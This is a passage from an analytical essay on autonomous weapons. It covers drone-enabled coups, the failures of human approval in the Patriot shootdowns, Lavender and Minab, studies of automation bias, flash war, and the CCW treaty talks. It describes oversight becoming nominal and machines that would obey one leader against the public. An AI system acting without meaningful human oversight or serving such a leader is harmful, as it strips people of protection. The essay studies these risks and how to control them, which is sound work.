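His argument fits machines better than soldiers in one respect, because drones that simply follow instructions won't switch sides according to who is winning. A general who sends three battalions into the capital has to worry that one of them will defect, whereas a plotter can count on all of the drones. Davidson also told Filan that if 10 per cent of an automated army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would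 be enough. Designing military robots to stay inactive would reproduce the passivity that lets small coups succeed, even though it sounds cautious.

The comparison is weaker where most of the army is still human, because the small forces in the table won when other soldiers did nothing. Officers facing drones might still do nothing because they were unsure who was in charge or afraid of ending up on the losing side. But their reluctance to kill fellow soldiers would not protect a drone, since nobody is aboard. Soldiers in the streets are also a sign that part of the army has changed sides, while drones show only that someone controls some drones. If the drones belonged to a company, officers would probably find it easy to agree that they were under attack.

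A president has a better chance of keeping the army passive than an outsider with a private drone force, because he is its lawful commander and the drones would carry its markings. An officer who fired on them would seem to be rebelling. The historical cases therefore support the fear about heads of state more than the fear about outsiders.

Holding a capital also takes longer than frightening its residents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each small drone could fly for half an hour and then needed an hour on the ground to recharge. Only a third of the 10,000, about 3,300, could be in the air at once, and crews or machines would have to recharge and relaunch nearly 6,700 every hour. Arresting ministers and occupying offices would still take soldiers or the robots that Forethought assumes, so the whole force would have to be much larger than 10,000 drones.

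Drones are better suited to clearing a crowd, a shorter task that depends more on fear. Davidson expects that a president with a robot army would probably make protesters go home rather than shoot them all. Such an army would have solved Mubarak's problem in January 2011, when his police had lost control of the streets and his army would not use force. It would have helped the Moscow plotters less if their own indecision was part of the problem, though they might have hesitated less with a force they could trust.

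### The people a drone force would still need

Even a force with no pilots depends on other people, some of whom could refuse.

| People | What they could withhold | When the leader would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers and suppliers | New drones and spare parts | Weeks or months later |
| Storage and launch crews | Access to the drones | Before the first flight |
| Maintenance staff | Repairs and recharging | Within hours or days |
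| Programmers | Changes to what the software permits | Before any operation it does not yet allow |
| Communications staff | The network that carries orders | Before launch, but much less afterwards |

The people who make and support autonomous drones could restrain a leader by refusing, as soldiers can, only if they knew what the leader intended, could stop it in time, and were hard to replace. Factory workers usually can't know the leader's intentions or act in time, since they may have built the drones years earlier. Communications staff could block an order that had to pass through them, but they could not recall an autonomous weapon that no longer needed a communications link.

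Storage and launch crews come closest to soldiers. They would be present at the launch and would probably notice if the drones were leaving for the capital instead of the border. But a leader might not need many of them. At the rate supposed earlier, one person for every twenty small drones, 10,000 drones would need 500 people. At one person per thousand drones, they would need only ten. Even 500 is few enough that a leader could choose them for their loyalty and pay them well, as rulers already do with palace guards.

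Programmers' refusal matters most if the weapons contain limits that someone has to remove. If the software will not operate over the country's own cities, for example, the leader needs a few skilled people to change it, and he cannot easily replace them with loyal amateurs. If the software carries out any order from whoever holds the top command, he doesn't need the programmers, who could have refused only years earlier, when they designed it.

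Civilians can also refuse to cooperate. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if a country had automated only its army, a coup would still cause uproar and bring everything to a halt. He told Filan that a military government in Ghana eventually returned power to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. In Iran in late 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income while most of his army still obeyed him. Drones could frighten strikers but not do their work, so a leader would have to automate far more than the army to replace them.

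Workers' refusal is therefore a check on leaders, but a slower one than soldiers' refusal. It can make a country ungovernable over months, though it gives much less protection to protesters on the night a leader decides to clear a square.

### The dangers that soldiers bring

Replacing soldiers would also remove some dangers, because armies have often tried to seize power for themselves rather than to restrain leaders. There were around ten coup attempts a year during the Cold War, more than there were elections, Singh says in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022). The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the number at about a dozen a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. Burkina Faso had two in 2022, eight months apart. In Singh's data, 80 per cent of the countries of sub-Saharan Africa and 67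 per cent of those in Latin America had at least one attempt in the second half of the twentieth century.

Not all of these harmed the public. Coups are also a common way of removing dictators, according to Good Authority. An army that could not mutiny would be safer for both elected governments and tyrants.

Soldiers also commit massacres that nobody at the top has planned. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American troops killed several hundred unarmed villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between some of the soldiers and the people they were about to kill, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Drones that followed lawful orders would not have started the massacre, but if they had obeyed unlawful ones, none would have intervened to protect the villagers as Thompson did.

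Davidson thinks machines could in principle be better than people at resisting coups. American soldiers are strongly committed to democracy, he told 80,000 Hours, but some might support a coup if the government seemed corrupt and failing. Because designers are not bound by human psychology, they might build an AI that refused to take part in more circumstances than a soldier would. For this to work, the AI would have to refuse orders from the president as well as the generals, and the company that made it would have to be prevented from changing its values afterwards.

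A country's current army determines how much the country would gain from such machines, or lose from merely obedient ones. Where officers overthrow the government every few years, even a force that obeys only the president removes the danger of a coup, although it may make him impossible to remove. Obedient drones remove very little danger in a country whose army has not attempted a coup for generations and would probably refuse to fire on a crowd, and the public there loses most of the protection that soldiers' refusal gave it.

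## Whether human approval still means control when attacks run at machine speed

The soldiers who refused to act in Algiers and Moscow knew what their commanders wanted and had hours or days to think about it. A person who approves attacks for a drone force may have only a few seconds and a picture on a screen to decide. If that person cannot tell a good target from a bad one, requiring their approval doesn't give anyone much control over the attacks.

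A supervisor can approve attacks without really controlling them. They may have too little time for each target, or too many targets to stay attentive. If all their information comes from the software that proposed the target, more time will not help them spot its mistakes. Supervisors are also under pressure to agree, because they will have to explain to a commander why they rejected a genuine target, but can point to the machine's recommendation if they approve a false one.

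### One supervisor and sixty drones

Suppose that each drone in a force proposes a target once every five minutes, and that one supervisor does nothing but review the proposals. The time available for each is:

seconds per proposal = 60 ÷ (number of drones × proposals per drone per minute)

The last column of the table shows how many supervisors the force would need if they spent 30 seconds on each proposal. All the inputs are invented.

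| Drones | Proposals per minute | Seconds for each, with one supervisor | Supervisors needed at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 50 | 1 |
| 60 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 600 | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

One person can supervise six drones fairly carefully but not sixty. Real conditions would probably make this harder, because the drones would propose targets in bunches. If all sixty reached a town together and each proposed a target within the same minute, the supervisor would have one second to judge each target.

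Human control depends a lot on what happens to the attack proposals that the supervisor doesn't reach. With a human in the loop, a drone that gets no answer doesn't attack, so the force misses some targets when the supervisor is overloaded. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless the supervisor stops it. If sixty drones sent twelve proposals a minute, a supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each would review two, and the other ten attacks would go ahead unexamined.

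### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there are many more aircraft to mistake for missiles.

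On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radar missile. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the deaths to several failures that coincided rather than to a single cause.

Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard failed within two weeks, when radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile and the officer in charge ordered the launchers brought to ready. He only meant the crews to prepare, and did not realise that his order was the last human step before a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There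 was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 with its own sensor and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley, who had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and their superiors encouraged. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding attributes the shootdowns to an earlier cause, the way the military buys and develops software.

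The crews also had to pick out missiles that were far rarer than aircraft flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 flights by aircraft. If Patriot had observed all those flights and mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew told that the system was 99.99 per cent accurate would be unlikely to expect such a high share of false alarms.

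Hawley concludes that people are very poor at watching a machine for rare failures. A general told Hawley's laboratory that the job was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but in Hawley's experience officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console met the requirement. Like Scharre, he still thinks that defence against a large missile attack requires a high level of automation.

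The 2003 crews believed missiles were coming at them, so they had less time to decide than attackers usually do. The case is therefore stronger evidence about defensive weapons than about drones searching for people. It still shows that adding a human step achieves little if the human misunderstands what the step will do. A similar accident happened in December 2024, when an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*.

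### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for assassination. Lavender, which like Habsora was not an autonomous weapon, scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and its list reached as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune's summary (2024). Abraham's sources said the army knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate.

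In an extract from *Lavender* (Longreads, 2024), Abraham writes that officers did not have to check why the machine had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. *Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the officer as saying he "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

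An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 people in about 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, it would take about nine years. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking their sex would not remove any of the men among them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives required analysts to verify each target independently and its procedures required an assessment of expected civilian harm.

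The statement describes the army's rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the American researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

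If Kahn and colleagues are right, humans had more control than the first reports suggested, but fewer people held it. With a scoring system, a commander can add thousands of names in one decision by lowering the required score, and the officers who review those names afterwards have no say in setting that score.

### When everyone relies on the same record

More time would not help a supervisor whose only information is wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and a UN mission later reported 157. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. They used the Maven Smart System, which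 combines intelligence from many sources and helps rank targets.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

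Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. Human verification might not have helped, because a reviewer who relied on the database would have seen a military facility. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials blame the people who compiled the target lists, and argues that better use of AI might have caught the error. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express), which relies largely on Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon inquiry, also cites hurried procedures and heavy reliance on AI as causes. No public evidence shows that software chose the school without human involvement, and the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*,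 2026).

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system gave no warning.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

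Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. But switching was often right, so these figures measure reliance on the AI, not mistakes.

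Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, against 18 per cent for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told their adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training. The researchers think military education may explain the difference between cadets and civilians, though the study's design cannot prove it.

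The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds analysed, which would mean that excessive distrust was much more common than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because the number of rounds analysed almost equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include people who kept an answer that the AI had agreed with.

Distrust of a computer can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

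These results are encouraging about trained officers, but the task was easier than a supervisor's job would be. The cadets identified each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, while a supervisor of drones would usually see the machine's answer first. The cadets also judged ten aircraft instead of hundreds, with no commander waiting. The experiment could not test whether people notice a mistake without being prompted, as a human on the loop must. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for supervisors to catch.

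### The fear of a flash war

Two automated forces might also respond to each other so quickly that the fighting would escalate before people on either side could intervene. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. Trading algorithms behaved unexpectedly and made the fall worse, and the market lost about $1 trillion, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

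Suppose two countries patrol a border with autonomous drones programmed to shoot back and summon others. One drone malfunctions and fires. If the number of drones in the fight doubles every ten seconds, there will be about a thousand after 100 seconds. An officer who needs five minutes to find out what is happening will be much too late to prevent a battle that neither government wanted.

Russell adds that autonomous weapons fighting each other must change their behaviour quickly, because a predictable weapon loses. This makes them hard to control, and an army could not rehearse the encounter properly without its enemy's software.

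The comparison with the stock market is imperfect because share orders take a fraction of a second, while drones have to fly to the fight. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone ten kilometres away needs six minutes to arrive, and each side has a limited number of drones nearby. A clash between drones would therefore probably slow down sooner than a market crash, though missiles would leave less time.

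After 2010, markets introduced "circuit breakers" that suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast. In a *Foreign Policy* article that CNAS (2018) summarises, Scharre warned that battlefields have no such device. An exchange can suspend trading for everybody at once, but no authority can make two armies stop fighting, and a side that stopped alone might lose its drones. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades in 2010, and prices recovered most of their losses the same day, whereas deaths in an attack can't be reversed.

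Governments have more reason than traders to keep their machines from interacting. Trading firms make money by letting their algorithms interact all day, while most governments want to avoid an accidental war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated modes, but armed forces have seldom used them in combat, as Scharre has observed of air defences. The idea of a flash war is extrapolated from markets, and no case has been recorded. A sudden skirmish between machines seems more likely than a whole war, because leaders would still have to decide whether to send in the rest of their forces. They might decide badly if they believed the skirmish was deliberate.

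A person can catch a machine's error when there is time, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A satellite system signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few, and ground radars showed nothing, so he correctly reported a false alarm. He had minutes to think, and the radars gave him information independent of the satellites.

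### Four remedies

| Remedy | Error | Escalation | Concentration of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Helps if the supervisor has time and independent information | Slows both sides, but may leave a defender too slow | One obedient supervisor is enough |
| Limits on area and duration | Help, because a commander can check a small area beforehand | Keep a clash local and short | Do little to prevent an attack on one city |
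| Power to halt | Helps only after someone notices a mistake | Works best if both sides stop | Depends on who holds the power |
| Cap on targets per supervisor | Gives each supervisor more time | Slows attacks | Makes larger attacks require more people |

Unlike the other remedies, limits on area and duration don't depend on anyone staying alert during the attack. A commander sets them beforehand, and a drone that has lost its radio link can still stay within them. They would keep the border drones in the example from pursuing each other into a town. But they would do little to stop a leader who wants to clear a square of protesters, because that takes only a small area and a single evening.

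A power to halt an attack usually works too late for the first victims. The officer in charge of the Patriot batteries could in theory have destroyed the missile after launch, but did not realise in time that he needed to. Halting is more useful against repeated errors, if someone has a duty to order it. Brian Hudson argues in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. To halt a flash war, the two sides would need a way to agree quickly to stop. If only the head of state can order a halt, that power does not protect people from an attack the head of state wants.

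A cap on targets does most to restore the old link between the size of an attack and the number of people it takes:

supervisors needed = targets per hour ÷ cap per supervisor

If each supervisor is capped at 20 targets an hour, they have three minutes per target, and an attack on 1,000 targets in one hour takes 50 supervisors. Any of them might object or warn someone. The cap would not correct a false record like the one at Minab, since all 50 would rely on the same record, and an army under attack would be tempted to suspend the cap.

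Armed forces are moving toward using fewer people to select targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of an American army corps that used Maven and twenty people to match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 had no formal veto, but many would have noticed if the targets had been in their own capital.

Even a perfect approval process would not stop an officer who approves whatever he is ordered to. An officer loyal to the president could meet a strict standard of meaningful human control and still approve the killing of every opposition leader on the president's list, and better information would only help him find them. Requiring several officials to consent addresses this problem more directly, because it changes who can authorise the attack rather than how well the targets are checked.

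## What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

No treaty limits how many targets one person may approve or requires several officials to consent to a drone attack. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and have agreed on a description of them and some general principles. On 21 November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

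The talks take place under the CCW, which consists of a short framework treaty and separate protocols. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the weapons the protocols cover. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably take the form of another protocol, which each state could choose whether to join.

### Thirteen years of talks

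According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's members first put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013, and experts met informally in each of the next three years. A formal group of government experts then took over and produced eleven guiding principles in 2019.

| Year | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions raised by the technology |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" |
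| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding |

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, because they know that nobody can impose a rule on them. It also lets any of them demand deletions in return for not objecting.

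Disputes over procedure can use up the little time available. Reaching Critical Will reports that the annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The expert group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript, records the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarising the report at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The report describes what counts as an autonomous weapon and confirms that international humanitarian law applies. It requires "control and human judgment" so that users comply with that law, lists ways to reduce risks, and covers who is accountable.

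An earlier draft went further than the adopted text. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the passages that states had to keep. One prohibited using these weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Another required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Brazilian delegate said the adopted text contains neither. Norway's delegate regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

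Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name those delegations. The cuts weaken the requirement for human control, because a commander can hardly control a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict.

Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording its own interpretation of the elements. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that they created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control. In Türkiye's view, even "must" only restated a state's existing duties. The ICRC's delegate complained, somewhat similarly, that the report mostly recalled general principles instead of giving practical guidance to people who build and use the weapons.

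### Why governments disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that states have talked for long enough. Austria fears that without a treaty, countries will develop conflicting interpretations of the law. New Zealand wants lasting common obligations. Mexico argues that the remaining disagreements are a reason to negotiate, because they show which issues need a decision. The ICRC's delegate told the September meeting that the experts had finished their task.

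Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could make compliance easier, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Supporters of a treaty also accept that existing law applies, but they want specific rules too. For example, a rule that allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature would be easier to check than a general duty to avoid excessive harm, which someone has to judge for each attack.

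In September, the United States said the experts still needed to clarify how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In early October it suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within one year, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

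Israel said little in September beyond praising the CCW and insisting that the elements did not prejudge the form of any agreement. India opposed anything that would impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and wanted the group to keep deliberating and to compare how countries apply the agreed principles. Its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities", which for India include nuclear-armed neighbours.

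China supports developing rules but asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Excélsior reports that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a calculated ambiguity, because it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the countries seeking new law, but "on use only". A rule limited to use would let a government build and store the weapons, so it could already have them if it decided to break the rule.

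Singapore's delegate raised a practical objection that a binding agreement would hardly be effective without the states that develop and use these weapons. However, waiting for all of those states to join would limit the agreement to terms that the least willing of them would accept.

### What happened in November

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that states did not reach consensus on the proposal.

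Early on 21 November, countries at UN talks agreed to develop an international pact on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" and settled for "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate". Either word allows the experts to draft a complete treaty. A News reports that they will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, but any state can object again when the experts' two years of work end.

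Nakamitsu called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable. This conference asked for an instrument, whereas the 2021 conference had asked only for "possible measures", but the opponents of a treaty gave up very little.

#### Who blocked the treaty

Khaama Press and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) name the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. RTS and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) mention only the United States and Russia. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia.

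These accounts partly describe different kinds of obstruction. The News International reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Russia could therefore have done the most to delay the meeting even if Washington was just as opposed to a treaty.

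The press reports probably also leave out some quieter opponents. Human Rights Watch also blamed India for the failure of the 2021 conference. Türkiye said in September that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, but none of these reports on the November outcome names it. When decisions require consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent while others object.

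### The vote at the United Nations

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior reported 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the same five opponents but attributes the vote to the full Assembly, which normally votes on the committee's texts some weeks later.

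Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records a committee vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 votes to 6. The Assembly had passed earlier resolutions with 152 votes in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Support was broad from the start and has not grown since 2024. The texts have become more demanding, though the 2025 resolution only asked the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

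Voting for such a resolution commits a government to very little, because Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding. Fewer states have endorsed a particular text as a basis for talks. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 in August 2026, up from the 42 that joined a Brazilian statement in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

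### Negotiating without the opponents

Of those 70 or so states, 66 belong to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested in September that states explore this route. But states that are ready to negotiate may not be willing to force a conference on the United States and Russia, and members would probably still expect to adopt any protocol by consensus.

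States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. In October 1996 Canada invited willing states to write a ban, and they signed one in Ottawa fourteen months later. Human Rights Watch recommended an independent process for autonomous weapons after the 2021 failure. In their reports just after the November 2026 conference, A News and Khaama Press mentioned no government that had begun one.

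Some supporters of a treaty are reluctant to negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen divisions. Russia, India and South Korea also want the subject to stay in the CCW. Keeping it there lets Russia block any decision.

### Whether the rules would reach small groups

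A treaty mainly binds the states that join it. A 2001 amendment to the CCW extends the convention's rules to every side in a civil war, including rebels, if the state where the war is fought has accepted the amendment. But a group that never signed it may see little reason to obey, and the convention does not cover a terrorist cell or a gang outside any armed conflict. Ordinary criminal law already forbids what such people would do with drones.

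Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, has persuaded dozens of armed groups to renounce anti-personnel mines. But a movement that wants to govern territory and gain recognition has more reason to make such a promise than a small group planning a massacre.

Rules for suppliers would probably do more. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids members to transfer these weapons to anyone, and its 1996 rules on mines forbid transfers to anyone except states. The ICRC's August paper warns that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that others could use them for crime or terrorism. Yet the ICRC's draft prohibition covers only developing and using the weapons, not selling, storing or giving them away. A treaty meant to keep such weapons from small groups would need to cover those activities too. Even then, as Russell and Scharre agree, it would not prevent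 small attacks with home-made weapons.

### Whether the rules would restrain a leader

The CCW covers armed conflict, and the 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and sporadic violence. A new protocol may set its own scope, but the experts did not settle on a wider one. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), brackets the phrase "within the scope of the application of the CCW", which means that states have not agreed on it. The final elements, as In den Bosch summarizes them, tie human control to the law "applicable in armed conflict". They would therefore most likely not cover a president who used autonomous drones to clear a square of protesters.

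The ICRC says that using autonomous weapons against people would probably violate human rights law, because police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC's draft prohibition applies "in all circumstances", which might cover policing if states also gave the protocol a wider scope than the rest of the convention. Without such a rule, courts would have to apply general human rights principles to each case.

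The elements would not limit how much force one leader commands. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise the required control "directly or indirectly", and a president who ordered every attack himself would be exercising it directly. The chairman's summary sets no limit on the number of weapons and no minimum number of people who must agree to their use.

States have accepted limits on the number of weapons they hold before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped how many tanks, artillery pieces and combat aircraft each side could have, and let the other side's inspectors count them. A similar cap on armed drones could help with both the fear of mass attacks and the fear of lethal power concentrated in few hands. But small drones are much easier to hide and replace than tanks, and Russia eventually abandoned the treaty.

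### Checking compliance

The landmine and chemical weapons treaties show how much stronger an agreement on autonomous weapons could be than the September elements, and where stronger agreements still fail.

| | Landmine treaty (1997) | Chemical weapons treaty (1993) | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Bans making, storing, transferring and using anti-personnel mines | Bans the same for chemical weapons | Mostly restate existing law |
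| Who checks | States report yearly and can request a fact-finding mission | A permanent international inspectorate | States review their own weapons |
| Use at home | Banned | Banned, but police may use tear gas | Probably not covered |
| Major powers | United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined | All five except Israel joined | All five accepted the text, which is not binding |

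A ban on possession gives other countries more warning of an attack than a ban on use alone. Under a ban on use, a government can legally keep the weapons and breaks no rule until it attacks. Under a ban on possession, it has to destroy them, as the members of the landmine treaty did with more than 50 million stored mines. It must then rebuild its stock before attacking, which takes time and involves many people who might reveal the plan.

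The landmine treaty supports Singapore's objection in one respect. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A country that gave up autonomous weapons while its neighbour kept them might come under similar pressure to reverse that decision.

Autonomous drones would be harder to verify than mines because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may look the same. The experts' description depends on what a weapon can do, so a government could not escape it by promising to keep the autonomous mode switched off. But an inspector would have to know what the software can do, and the owner could install different software after the inspector left. Türkiye has already said that the elements should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

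Chemical industry inspectors have a similar problem, since many poisonous chemicals have peaceful uses. States must declare factories and certain chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. Drone inspectors could probably find a factory that made tens of thousands of aircraft, but if piloted drones remained legal, finding it would not prove a violation. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered the software from wreckage, so investigators may sometimes be able to identify an autonomous weapon after an attack.

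Good inspections may also fail to stop a government determined to attack its own people. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than eighty people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. The investigators also found that the Islamic State had used mustard gas in Syria in 2015.

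## Limits on who can command autonomous weapons

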